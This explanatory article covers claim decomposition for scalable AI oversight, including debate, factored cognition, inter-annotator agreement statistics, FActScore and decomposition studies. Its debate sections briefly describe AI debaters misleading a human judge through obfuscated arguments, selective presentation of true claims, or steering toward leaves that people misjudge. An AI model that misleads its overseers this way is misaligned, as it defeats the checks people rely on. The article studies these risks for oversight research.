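# Can natural-language claims be broken into parts that people judge reliably?

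## What is a leaf claim, and why does AI oversight need one?

Claim decomposition means replacing a claim that is hard to judge with several smaller claims that are easier to judge. Fact-checkers do this to news stories, researchers do it to text that language models produce, and several proposals for supervising AI systems depend on it. An ordinary argument shows the idea well enough. Suppose Maria is choosing between two flats, and a friend tells her that the one on Hill Road will cost her less. Written out as a tree, the friend's argument looks like this:

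- Hill Road will cost Maria less per month than Mill Lane.
  - The rent at Hill Road is £100 lower.
    - The Hill Road lease sets the rent at £900 a month.
    - The Mill Lane lease sets the rent at £1,000 a month.
  - Getting to work from Hill Road costs only £60 more.
    - A monthly bus pass from Hill Road costs £60.
    - From Mill Lane, Maria can walk to work.

The top line is the root claim, the statement whose truth is in question. The two lines below it are subclaims, which the friend offers in support of the root. The four lines at the bottom are leaf claims, or leaves, which nobody splits any further. The judge is whoever decides whether each leaf is true. The whole structure is a claim tree, and the person or program that draws it up is the decomposer.

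A judge who gets the first leaf needs only the Hill Road lease. She doesn't have to know about the bus, the other flat, or even that Maria is moving. Four strangers could check the four leaves at the same time, and a fifth person could do the sum (£960 against £1,000).

### Why supervisors want small claims

Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate their outputs and pushing the systems towards what those people approve. This works only as far as people can tell good output from bad. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how well people can do this. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't perform others but can recognise success, such as when an oddly built robot does a backflip. On the hardest tasks, a person can be shown the finished answer and still not know whether it is right, because the flaw is too subtle or the answer is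 too long. One of the paper's examples is a 100-page summary of whether quantitative easing works.

Researchers call the problem of supervising that last kind of work scalable oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that even specialists often struggle to verify an AI system's solution in their own field. They also note that most earlier studies checked only whether judges reached the right verdict, and that researchers rarely checked whether a judge who rejected a bad solution had found what was wrong with it. A judge who can say that step 14 is false gives the developer much more to train on than one who rejects the report on a vague suspicion, and she may be able to identify that error even if the report as a whole is beyond her.

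### Factored cognition

The most direct way to use leaf claims is to divide them among many people. *Factored Cognition*, from the nonprofit Ought, describes a research project on whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers who mostly lack context and "don't know the big picture". Its thought experiment starts with what one person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. If she also has 100 assistants, each as able as she is and with 15 minutes of their own, and their answers come back at once, she can do much more. Every assistant can then have 100 assistants, and so on down the tree, without anyone thinking for more than 15 minutes. The open question is which problems stay out of reach however large the tree grows. Ought later tried dividing work this way on short arguments about film reviews.

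A training method called amplification builds on this idea. A person splits a question into parts, an AI system answers each part, the person combines those answers into one, and the system learns to produce the combined answer directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) describes the method as a way to handle tasks that an expert can decompose but can't solve directly.

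That asks a lot of the expert, who has to find the right split. In a comment on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. In the strong version, a human can either answer any question correctly or break it into subquestions and combine their answers correctly. The weak version says only that a good tree of subquestions exists, and someone else may have to find it. In a good tree, a human can verify the answer at every leaf. At every point higher up, a human can verify that the answer follows if the answers below it are right, and never approves a wrong answer when the answers below it are correct. Amplification needs the strong version, but Shah argues that debate can work with the weak one if the debaters are capable enough to find the tree.

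### Debate

In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

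The judge never hears about the beaches, or about Alaska in February. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, which is far too big to show anyone, so the debate follows a single path down it. That path can be evidence about the rest of the tree because each debater chooses the best points available. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali, she would have used it. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go masters is probably the better player by counting the score at the end of one game. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as a claim to test in each setting.

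The narrowing can be very fast. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, which is too many for the judge to count. Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which determines her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge checks to see whether it is prime.

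Another version saves even more of the judge's time. One debater writes out an entire computation, and the other points to one step they say is wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a circuit of $s$ logic gates, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits: the address of the disputed gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

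A logic gate is a very good leaf because anyone who has the rule can evaluate it correctly, so judges agree. The proposals, however, are meant for disputes in ordinary language, where the last step is a sentence. Some of these sentences are easy to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems arguing over a large software change until they disagree only about which version of a library the live system runs. A person can look that up without reading the code. Irving and colleagues give a much harder example, a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference about "forgetful functors", and the judge has to check its logic without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, and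 they ask whether people are any good at it.

The two schemes also differ in how much depends on each leaf. In a factored evaluation, many people judge many leaves, and a single mistake may or may not matter. In a debate, the verdict can depend on a single leaf that the debaters chose. The debaters may also never reach a useful leaf if one side builds an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. Even when the verdict is correct, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the debaters can still choose which true claims to show the judge, and in what order.

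### Three conditions that must hold together

A verdict built from leaves is useful only if the judges agree about the leaves, they are right about them, and the truth of the leaves makes the root true. The example of Maria's flat shows that these are separate conditions, though it is easy to establish one and talk as if the others followed.

Suppose Mill Lane is fifty minutes on foot from her office. One judge decides she can walk to work and another decides she can't, though both have the distance right, because the leaf doesn't define "can walk". The verdict on the root then depends on which judge receives the leaf.

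Two judges could also agree on the wrong rent if they both saw £900 in the Hill Road lease and missed a clause on the last page that raises it to £980.

Suppose every leaf is true and every judge is correct, but heating at Hill Road costs £90 a month more and no leaf mentions it. Maria still takes the more expensive flat.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, make a similar distinction between the last two conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs has one branch for the structure of the tree and another for the accuracy of the human judgements that go into it. They expect random errors to average out over training, so they worry about systematic errors, where judges are wrong in the same direction. Such errors can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Recchia,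 Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors.

Buhl and colleagues worry that an argument could define the same term differently in different subclaims. Suppose the Hill Road lease counts four weeks as a "month" and the Mill Lane lease means a calendar month. Hill Road's £900 rent is then £975 per calendar month, and with the bus pass, Hill Road costs more than Mill Lane. Each leaf is true under its own lease's definition, so a judge who sees only one leaf can't notice the mismatch.

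It also matters which leaves the judges get right. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute's work on debate, distinguishes the questions people normally receive from leaf questions shaped by trained debaters. A low error rate on the normal questions doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the leaf questions, because the debaters could concentrate on the small share that people get wrong.

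The rate at which two judges agree limits how accurate they can be on average, but a high rate doesn't show that they are accurate. If they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no claim that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. So two judges who disagree on 10 claims out of 100 have made at least 10 errors in 200 judgements, and their average accuracy can't exceed 95 percent. It could be much lower, because both may be wrong on any of the other 90 claims.

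### How to measure agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent judges give the same label to the same item. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which they match. Take two judges who each label 100 claims as supported or unsupported by some evidence:

| | Judge B: supported | Judge B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: supported | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge A: unsupported | 5 | 5 | 10 |
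| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 90 of the 100 claims, but chance alone would give 82 percent agreement. Each judge says "supported" nine times in ten. If they did that at random, without reading anything, both would say "supported" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the claims and both would say "unsupported" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judges actually covered. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

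$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The same guide treats values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, though such cut-offs are arbitrary conventions. By this convention, judges who agree nine times in ten fall short.

Kappa is low here entirely because the mix of labels is lopsided. If the judges had again matched on 90 claims, but with 45 "supported" and 45 "unsupported", and had disagreed on the other 10, five in each direction, chance agreement would drop to 50 percent and kappa would rise to 0.80.

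Krippendorff's alpha is based on a similar idea but counts disagreements, and it works with more than two judges and with missing labels. It compares the observed rate of disagreement with the rate expected from drawing pairs at random from all the judges' labels. In the worked example, those rates are 10 percent and about 18.1 percent, so alpha is 1 − 10/18.1, or about 0.45.

Both statistics can behave oddly when one label dominates. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), an analysis of AI harms discussed on social media, two annotators judged most of the items they checked to be correct. Kappa fell to 0.000 in some subsets where one annotator had given every item the same label. The paper attributes this to the skewed labels and gives more weight to Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and shows strong reliability throughout. (For the table above, AC1 is about 0.88,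 twice the kappa.) This preference has some merit, since the annotators did agree most of the time. But an annotator who never labels an item "incorrect" has given no evidence that they would notice an incorrect one, and a kappa of zero is a fair warning of that.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) deals with the problem by giving the raw percentage alongside kappa and alpha. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, also recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining where the disagreements fall. The worked case has only 100 claims, so the usual large-sample formula gives a 95 percent interval for kappa of roughly 0.12 to 0.77, which is too wide to show whether the two judges agree well or poorly. The disagreements also fall in the worst place for a supervisor looking for the one bad step in a long argument,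 since the judges agreed on only 5 of the 15 claims that at least one of them marked "unsupported".

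## How is a text split into atomic claims, and does the method matter?

Agreement between judges can be measured only after someone has split the text into a list of claims, and two careful people can split the same paragraph into lists of different lengths. If the verdict changes with the list, it depends on how the text was split as well as on the judges.

The unit that most researchers now use comes from work on summaries. People who summarise the same news stories choose different words and partly different facts, so comparing the wording is a poor way to score a summary. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) had annotators compare human summaries and mark pieces of information, called summary content units. A unit was no longer than a clause, and its weight was the number of summaries that contained it. Differences between the summaries helped to determine a unit's size. If one writer mentioned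 an arrest and its date while another mentioned only the arrest, the date became a separate unit.

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied a similar unit to text from language models. They define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. This is the same as an atomic claim, and it can be false despite the name. But they split one text at a time, with no parallel summaries to compare, so nothing outside the sentence shows where one piece of information ends and the next begins. They also dropped the weights.

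### How FActScore works

FActScore measures how much of a machine-written text a trusted source supports. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies and found that whole sentences were too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 percent of them had some pieces that Wikipedia supports and some that it doesn't. A judge who can only pass or fail such a sentence can't record whether it has one wrong date or is wrong throughout. If judges can also choose "partly supported", they may disagree about what counts as partly.

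FActScore asked three AI systems of the time for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the very obscure. InstructGPT, one of the three, split every sentence into atomic claims, and human annotators corrected its work. A separate group of freelance fact-checkers, who had passed a two-hour test, then compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography.

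One sentence in a biography of Ylona Garcia names three television shows in which she is supposed to have appeared. It became eight claims, paraphrased here:

| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | supported |
| Garcia was in *ASAP* | supported |
| The name *ASAP* abbreviates *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | supported |
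| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents* | not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a television programme | irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | irrelevant |

The second label in each pair depends on the first. If Garcia was never in the show, the kind of show it is doesn't matter to her biography.

For a response $y$, let $A_y$ be its list of atomic claims and $C$ the source. The score of the response is the share of claims that the source supports:

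$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. The published percentages show that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they lower the score just as unsupported ones do. The sentence about Garcia therefore scores 4 out of 8. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent overall, ChatGPT 58.3 percent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent.

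Paying people $4 to check each biography gets expensive, so Min and colleagues also built automated checkers that estimate the score, the best of them to within two percentage points. An accurate average can still hide many wrong labels, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. On ChatGPT's biographies, one checker came within 0.4 points of the human score but reached only 70.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of unsupported claims a checker finds with the share of its flagged claims that are in fact unsupported. Another reached 80.2 on F1 but missed the human score by 6.8 points, mostly because it labeled unsupported claims as supported. The first checker is therefore the better choice for ranking models, while finding the bad step in an argument requires the second.

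### Three assumptions, one of them doubtful

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is "undebatable", every claim is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there.

The first assumption matters most for anyone who hopes that splitting text into small claims will resolve disagreements between judges. Two fact-checkers labelled the same tenth of the data and agreed on about nine claims in ten. Min and colleagues attributed about 70 percent of the disagreements to claims whose support was open to debate, and 21 percent to plain mistakes.

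One such claim was that Chadwick Boseman was a producer. He was famous for other work, but he did produce one music video. Another was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but according to the article, Alexander Graham Bell had invented the metal detector about forty years before Fischer's patent.

These claims, such as "Boseman was a producer", are already about as small as claims get. The difficulty is the word "producer". A decomposer could replace the claim with "Boseman produced at least one music video", and judges would presumably agree. But the biography's wording was vaguer and more flattering, and judges would no longer be assessing it.

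Giving every claim equal weight has a more obvious flaw. The claim that *ASAP* is a TV show counts as much as the claim that Garcia appeared in it, so a writer can reduce an error's effect on the score by adding trivial facts.

As for the third assumption, Wikipedia gave two different starting years for Tim Fischer's term as Australia's ambassador to the Holy See, so the right label for a claim about it depended on which passage a judge found. Support from a source is also different from truth, so judges could correctly mark a claim as unsupported by Wikipedia even though it was true. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 unsupported claims about obscure people and found support for three of them.

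Min and colleagues warn against using the method where facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, and say it may not suit human writing that deceives on purpose or by implication. A supervisor reading an AI system's argument for a course of action may face all of these difficulties at once.

### How small is atomic?

"One piece of information" sounds like a rule until someone has to apply it. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, a collection of annotated ChatGPT answers for testing fact-checking programs, call the notion of "atomic" subjective and ambiguous. Their example is a sentence stating that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and, as such, does not have a king. A judge could check it as one statement. She could also check it as two:

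- Canada is a constitutional monarchy.
- Canada does not have a king.

Wang and colleagues ask for one property or fact per claim, which seems to favour splitting the sentence into two claims. But the words "as such" add a third, that a constitutional monarchy has no king. While Elizabeth II was alive, the two listed claims were true, since Canada had a queen. The third, missing from the list, was false, because many constitutional monarchies have kings. Whether the sentence passed would have depended on whether the decomposer counted "as such" as a fact.

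The choice changes scores even when nobody disputes a label. Take the sentence about Ylona Garcia again, and keep every judgement that the fact-checkers made:

| Split | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| One claim for each show | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| The published list | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The longer list scores higher, even though the sentence and Wikipedia are unchanged, because it adds three claims that are hard to get wrong and only two that count against the biography. With a different sentence, the longer list could just as easily score lower.

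Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, look to philosophy for something firmer. In the logical atomism that Bertrand Russell set out in 1918, an atomic fact is an individual thing's having a property, or a relation's holding between individual things, and all other facts are composed of these. (For Russell, a fact is the state of the world that makes a sentence true. Researchers on language models use the word for the sentence.) Wanner and colleagues combine this with neo-Davidsonian semantics, a way of analysing sentences that treats events as individuals too. On that analysis, "Hitchcock died on 29 April 1980 in Bel-Air" means that there was an event $e$ such that:

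$$\text{dying}(e) \wedge \text{of}(e, \text{Hitchcock}) \wedge \text{on}(e, \text{29 April 1980}) \wedge \text{in}(e, \text{Bel-Air})$$

Each part gives one property of the event or one relation between the event and something else. Written in English, the parts are claims such as "Hitchcock died", "Hitchcock died on 29 April 1980" and "Hitchcock died in Bel-Air".

This is much more definite than "one piece of information", but somebody still has to decide what the individuals are. A date could be one individual or three (a day, a month and a year), and "Bel-Air, California" could be one place or two. Wanner and colleagues note that none of the methods they tested split dates or places like these. A judge would probably gain little from a leaf stating that Hitchcock died on the 29th of some month.

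All four parts of the formula concern the same event, and splitting them into separate sentences loses that link. The loss doesn't matter in this example because Hitchcock died only once. But suppose a decomposer splits "Maria viewed the Hill Road flat on Tuesday" into "Maria viewed the Hill Road flat" and "Maria viewed a flat on Tuesday". If she viewed the Hill Road flat on Monday and one on Mill Lane on Tuesday, both new sentences are true even though the original is false.

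Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had a similar theory, wanted his elementary propositions to be independent, so that the truth of one never settled the truth of another. He later gave the theory up, partly because claims about colour aren't independent in this way, since a spot that is red all over can't also be green. Wanner and colleagues require only that each part is a claim made in the original sentence, not that the parts are independent. This is sensible, but it means that leaves can overlap and that one mistaken idea in the text can make several leaves false.

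A third definition makes size a number. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define the atomicity of a claim as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of pieces of atomic information})$$

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0, a claim with two facts has 1, and a claim with four has 2. (The name is confusing, because a higher atomicity means a less atomic claim.) The definition needs somebody to count the facts first, and Lu and colleagues start from the list that Min's annotators made. It does let them describe what happens when a decomposer goes too far. They split "The String is a collection of poetry" into "String exists", "String is a collection" and "The collection is composed of poetry", and give the results an atomicity of −1, because some of them say almost nothing.

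### What makes one split better than another

Some splits are clearly bad even without a rule for the size of a claim. Wanner and colleagues use the invented sentence that Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A good split has four claims: he was a mathematician, he was a philosopher, he was a food critic, and he was French. A list that omits the food criticism fails on coverage, one that keeps "philosopher and food critic" together fails on atomicity, and one that adds that he was an engineer fails on what they call coherence, because that claim isn't in the original sentence.

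A faithful split has to keep any errors in the original sentence. Babbage was an English engineer, but the decomposer should not use either fact when it splits a sentence about him. If it changed "French" to "English", the judge would approve every atomic claim even though the original sentence contains an error.

Each atomic claim must also make sense alone, which is the purpose of decontextualisation. A judge can't assess "It does not have a king" without knowing that "it" is Canada. Replacing a pronoun with a name isn't always enough. The same example answer, from *Factcheck-Bench*, says that Elizabeth II was queen of "15 other" Commonwealth realms. Wang and colleagues suggest two rewrites: she was queen of 16 realms including Canada, or of 15 realms other than Canada. The first requires the decomposer to do a sum, which it could get wrong.

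Making a claim stand alone tends to make it longer, which conflicts with keeping it small. When Wanner and colleagues split a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, two of the methods produced chains of claims, each repeating the previous one and adding a detail. If an early detail is wrong, every claim that repeats it fails, and the judge still has to find the error, which splitting was supposed to make unnecessary.

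*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five tests of a split. Three are familiar: the original sentence must imply every subclaim, the subclaims together must capture all the checkable facts, and each must be clear in isolation. The fourth is that evidence must be able to settle each subclaim, which rules out opinions. The fifth departs most from the usual tests, because it requires subclaims of the size that the checker handles best instead of one fact each.

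### How far apart the methods land

Wanner and colleagues ran several decomposers on the same 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models, and scored the results with the same automated checker. One decomposer was an ordinary program called PredPatt, which extracts statements from a grammatical analysis of the sentence and leaves a language model to turn them into readable English. The others prompted a language model directly. The table gives averages across the 12 models:

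| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Share that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with Russellian examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt asking to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| Prompt from WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

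One method produces more than twice as many claims as another from the same text. The low score obtained with PredPatt comes mostly from errors it makes when splitting the text. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a mention of Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Wikipedia supports neither claim, so PredPatt's errors lower the biographer's score.

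Without PredPatt, the average scores lie between 33.0 and 35.3 percent, and the longest and shortest lists give the same average. The scores of particular models change more. GPT-4 scores 51.1 percent with the Russellian prompt and 56.1 percent with the prompt that asks for as much splitting as possible. Some rankings also change. The open model Alpaca 65B beats InstructGPT by 44.0 percent to 40.1 with the Russellian prompt, but loses by 42.8 to 43.2 with WiCE's prompt.

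Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding every subclaim that the original sentence doesn't support. This raises the scores, because Wikipedia usually doesn't support those subclaims either. But with PredPatt left out again, the filtered averages range from 35.6 to 38.0 percent, a gap as wide as before. So most of the variation among the prompts must come from how they divide what the sentence actually said.

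Wanner and colleagues prefer the Russellian prompt because it produces the most subclaims that the original sentence supports, a count they call DecompScore. It produced 42.3 per biography, compared with 20.0 for WiCE's prompt. DecompScore is an odd measure of quality by itself, because a decomposer could raise it by repeating subclaims or adding trivial ones, so they also read examples. In a sentence about Hitchcock's "suspenseful and thrilling films", only the Russellian prompt separated the two adjectives. The examples in a prompt seemed to matter more than the instructions. Two prompts with different wording but the same examples split the sentence about Nash identically.

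People who correct machine-made splits tend to want fewer claims. In Min and colleagues' study, annotators merged InstructGPT's claims in 34 percent of cases and split them further in 18 percent. Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's splits with those of human annotators and found a different number of claims in 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT made more claims in 48 of these and fewer in 18.

The number of claims therefore differed in roughly one sentence out of four, which probably understates how differently people would split a text from scratch. Wang and colleagues' annotators edited a machine-made split, and people can easily leave an acceptable list unchanged. They also worked in pairs and discussed their differences until they agreed, so the comparison is between ChatGPT and an agreed human version. In the 211 sentences where the number of claims matched, the wording was also similar,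 with a word overlap of 0.88 out of 1.

More recent decomposers do well when people inspect their output. Magomere and colleagues trained a small model to process each sentence in four steps: find the checkable part, rewrite it so that it stands alone, note relations such as cause or comparison, and write the subclaims. The third step is meant to catch relations signalled by phrases like "as such". Human raters gave the results high marks on every criterion, which is good evidence that a decomposer can avoid adding or omitting information. The ratings don't show whether another split with equally high marks would have led to a different verdict.

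### Does splitting help a program to check claims?

Programs can check the same text thousands of times, both whole and in pieces, so they are the easiest way to test whether splitting makes verification more accurate. The results are much less favourable to splitting than its popularity suggests.

*MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking claims whole with checking them in parts, using ten existing datasets in which people had marked whether a document supports a claim. A language model split each claim, usually into two to four parts, and the claim passed only if every part did. Checkers were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on supported claims and their accuracy on unsupported ones. Splitting raised GPT-4's score from 75.3 to 75.6 percent and roughly doubled the cost. For seven smaller checkers, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Rewriting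 the claims to stand alone didn't help either, though *MiniCheck* suggests that the documents often supplied the missing context.

A good checker may already examine each part of a claim without being given the parts separately. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a claim that airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the source, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. Splitting the claim into four subclaims isolates the error, but an attentive reader will find it in the full sentence, and the best of the small checkers had been trained on artificial examples to do the same. Splitting may still be useful for finding the right documents, which most of these tests didn't require, and for showing a person where the error is.

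Evidence for each part may matter more than the splitting. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, took 399 complicated rumours that had circulated on Twitter during five news events and split them into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators labelled each subclaim and marked the sentences in news reports that bore on it. A language model with 14 billion parameters then judged the whole rumours. The table shows its macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 on true claims and its F1 on false ones, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

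| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Subclaims with predicted labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Subclaims with predicted labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

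Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when each subclaim comes with its own evidence and a reliable label. Their best result came from giving the model the correct label for every subclaim, and even then it did only moderately well on whole claims. Without labels, it did slightly worse than with no splitting. With labels the same model had predicted, some of the gain remained, but the score varied a good deal from run to run. Repeating the full evidence for every subclaim had no clear benefit even with correct labels, and with predicted labels the model did very badly. On MMM-Fact, a larger and more varied collection of claims, unlabelled subclaims with repeated evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

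Splitting has a better record when the aim is to find which part of a long answer is wrong. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, use no documents at all. They ask a model the same question several times and check whether its other answers back up each claim in the first one, on the theory that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it makes up. In the simplest version, the confidence in a claim $s$ is the average, over $m$ other answers $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, of the probability $p_e$ that the answer implies the claim:

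$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

Across several models and datasets, scoring individual claims was generally better at finding errors than scoring whole sentences. It also lets a program delete the doubtful claims and keep the rest of the sentence. The method can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

The best size for a claim seems to depend on the checker. Lu and colleagues gave several checkers the same material in pieces of different sizes and measured each checker's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved passages as evidence, one checker was most confident about claims with one fact, another about claims with two, and a third about claims with four. They attribute the mixed results of earlier work to the use of a fixed way of splitting, which suits some checkers and not others.

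Their tests count against the idea that finer splitting is better. In one, different methods further split claims from PerplexityAI's biographies that people had already reduced to single facts, and a claim counted as true only if all its parts were true. A checker based on Llama 3 judged 76 percent of the claims correctly when WiCE's prompt had split them, but only 24 percent when the Russellian prompt had. With four-fact claims from ChatGPT, the Russellian prompt did slightly better than WiCE's, at 85 percent against 81. The Russellian prompt, which has the highest DecompScore, can thus be among the best methods or by far the worst, depending on the claims it is given.

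Lu and colleagues then trained a decomposer that decides at each step whether to split again, using the rise in the checker's confidence as the reward. Confidence rose by 0.07 on average. On PerplexityAI's claims with two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12. On ChatGPT's claims, higher confidence did not bring higher accuracy. For those with four facts, a checker with retrieved passages was right 65 percent of the time after the new method and 84 percent after FActScore's. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the checker, which they think was too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims. The decomposer had learned to produce claims that the checker judged with high confidence, but on ChatGPT's material those judgments were often wrong.

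Magomere and colleagues trained their decomposer with rewards for correct verdicts and well-formed subclaims. It reached a macro-F1 of 71.75 percent across six test settings, with an average of 8.14 subclaims per text. FActScore's prompt, run on the same base model, produced 22.92 subclaims and scored about six points lower. Lu and colleagues' method produced 1.66 and also scored about six points lower, but it used a different checker, which may account for some of the difference. Magomere and colleagues' checker seems to work best with a moderate number of subclaims. However, the same checker supplied the rewards during training, and a person might well prefer longer or shorter subclaims.

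## Do people agree more on small claims than on whole texts?

Researchers who split texts for human judges usually expect the judges to agree more, since a clause contains less to disagree about than a page, and a yes-or-no question allows fewer answers than a scale from 1 to 100. Hardly any study tests this fairly, by having the same people judge the same texts both whole and in parts and measuring their agreement with the same statistic. The most direct evidence in favour of splitting comes from a study that compared ratings of whole texts with averages of many small judgements, but agreement on an average can differ from agreement on the judgements that go into it.

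### Whole summaries and their clauses

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied how people check whether a long summary is faithful to its source. It first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words. In 44 of these, people judged the summaries, nearly always by rating the whole summary at once. Only 12 of the 44 reported how much the judges agreed.

Krishna and colleagues then had people judge 120 summaries in both ways. The summaries covered science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and biomedical articles of about 3,000. People wrote some of the summaries and AI systems wrote the rest. For the whole-summary method, three people rated each summary, from 1 to 100 for the stories and from 0 to 5 for the biomedical articles. For the clause method, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks, mostly into clauses, and three people judged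 whether the source supported each one. For example, a clause in the instructions says that Lemuel knocks down Retief, and the right answer is no because Retief knocks down Lemuel in the story. Each judge's score for a summary was the share of its clauses that the judge marked as supported.

The table shows how far the three judges' scores for the same summary typically lay apart, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

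| Summaries | Ratings of the whole | Averages of clause judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The last row covers AI systems that copied much of their text from the articles until Krishna and colleagues blocked them from repeating any run of six words. Copied clauses are easy to check, and without the copying, the gain from using clauses falls from 4.5 points to 2.4.

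Rating clauses and rating whole summaries ranked the systems in the same order, but rating clauses gave narrower margins of error, which makes it better for comparing how faithful the systems' summaries are. Krishna and colleagues also conclude that people agree more about clauses than about whole summaries, but that doesn't follow from the table.

### Why an average is steadier than its parts

Suppose a judge's answer about each clause contains some random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors on different clauses are independent. The error in her average over $n$ clauses then has a standard deviation of

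$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With an error of 0.4 per clause and 25 clauses, the error in the summary's score is $0.4/\sqrt{25} = 0.08$, or 8 points out of 100. Two judges with that much error would give opposite answers on about a third of the clauses ($2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.32$), but their scores for the summary would still usually be close, because they make mistakes on different clauses and those mistakes mostly cancel.

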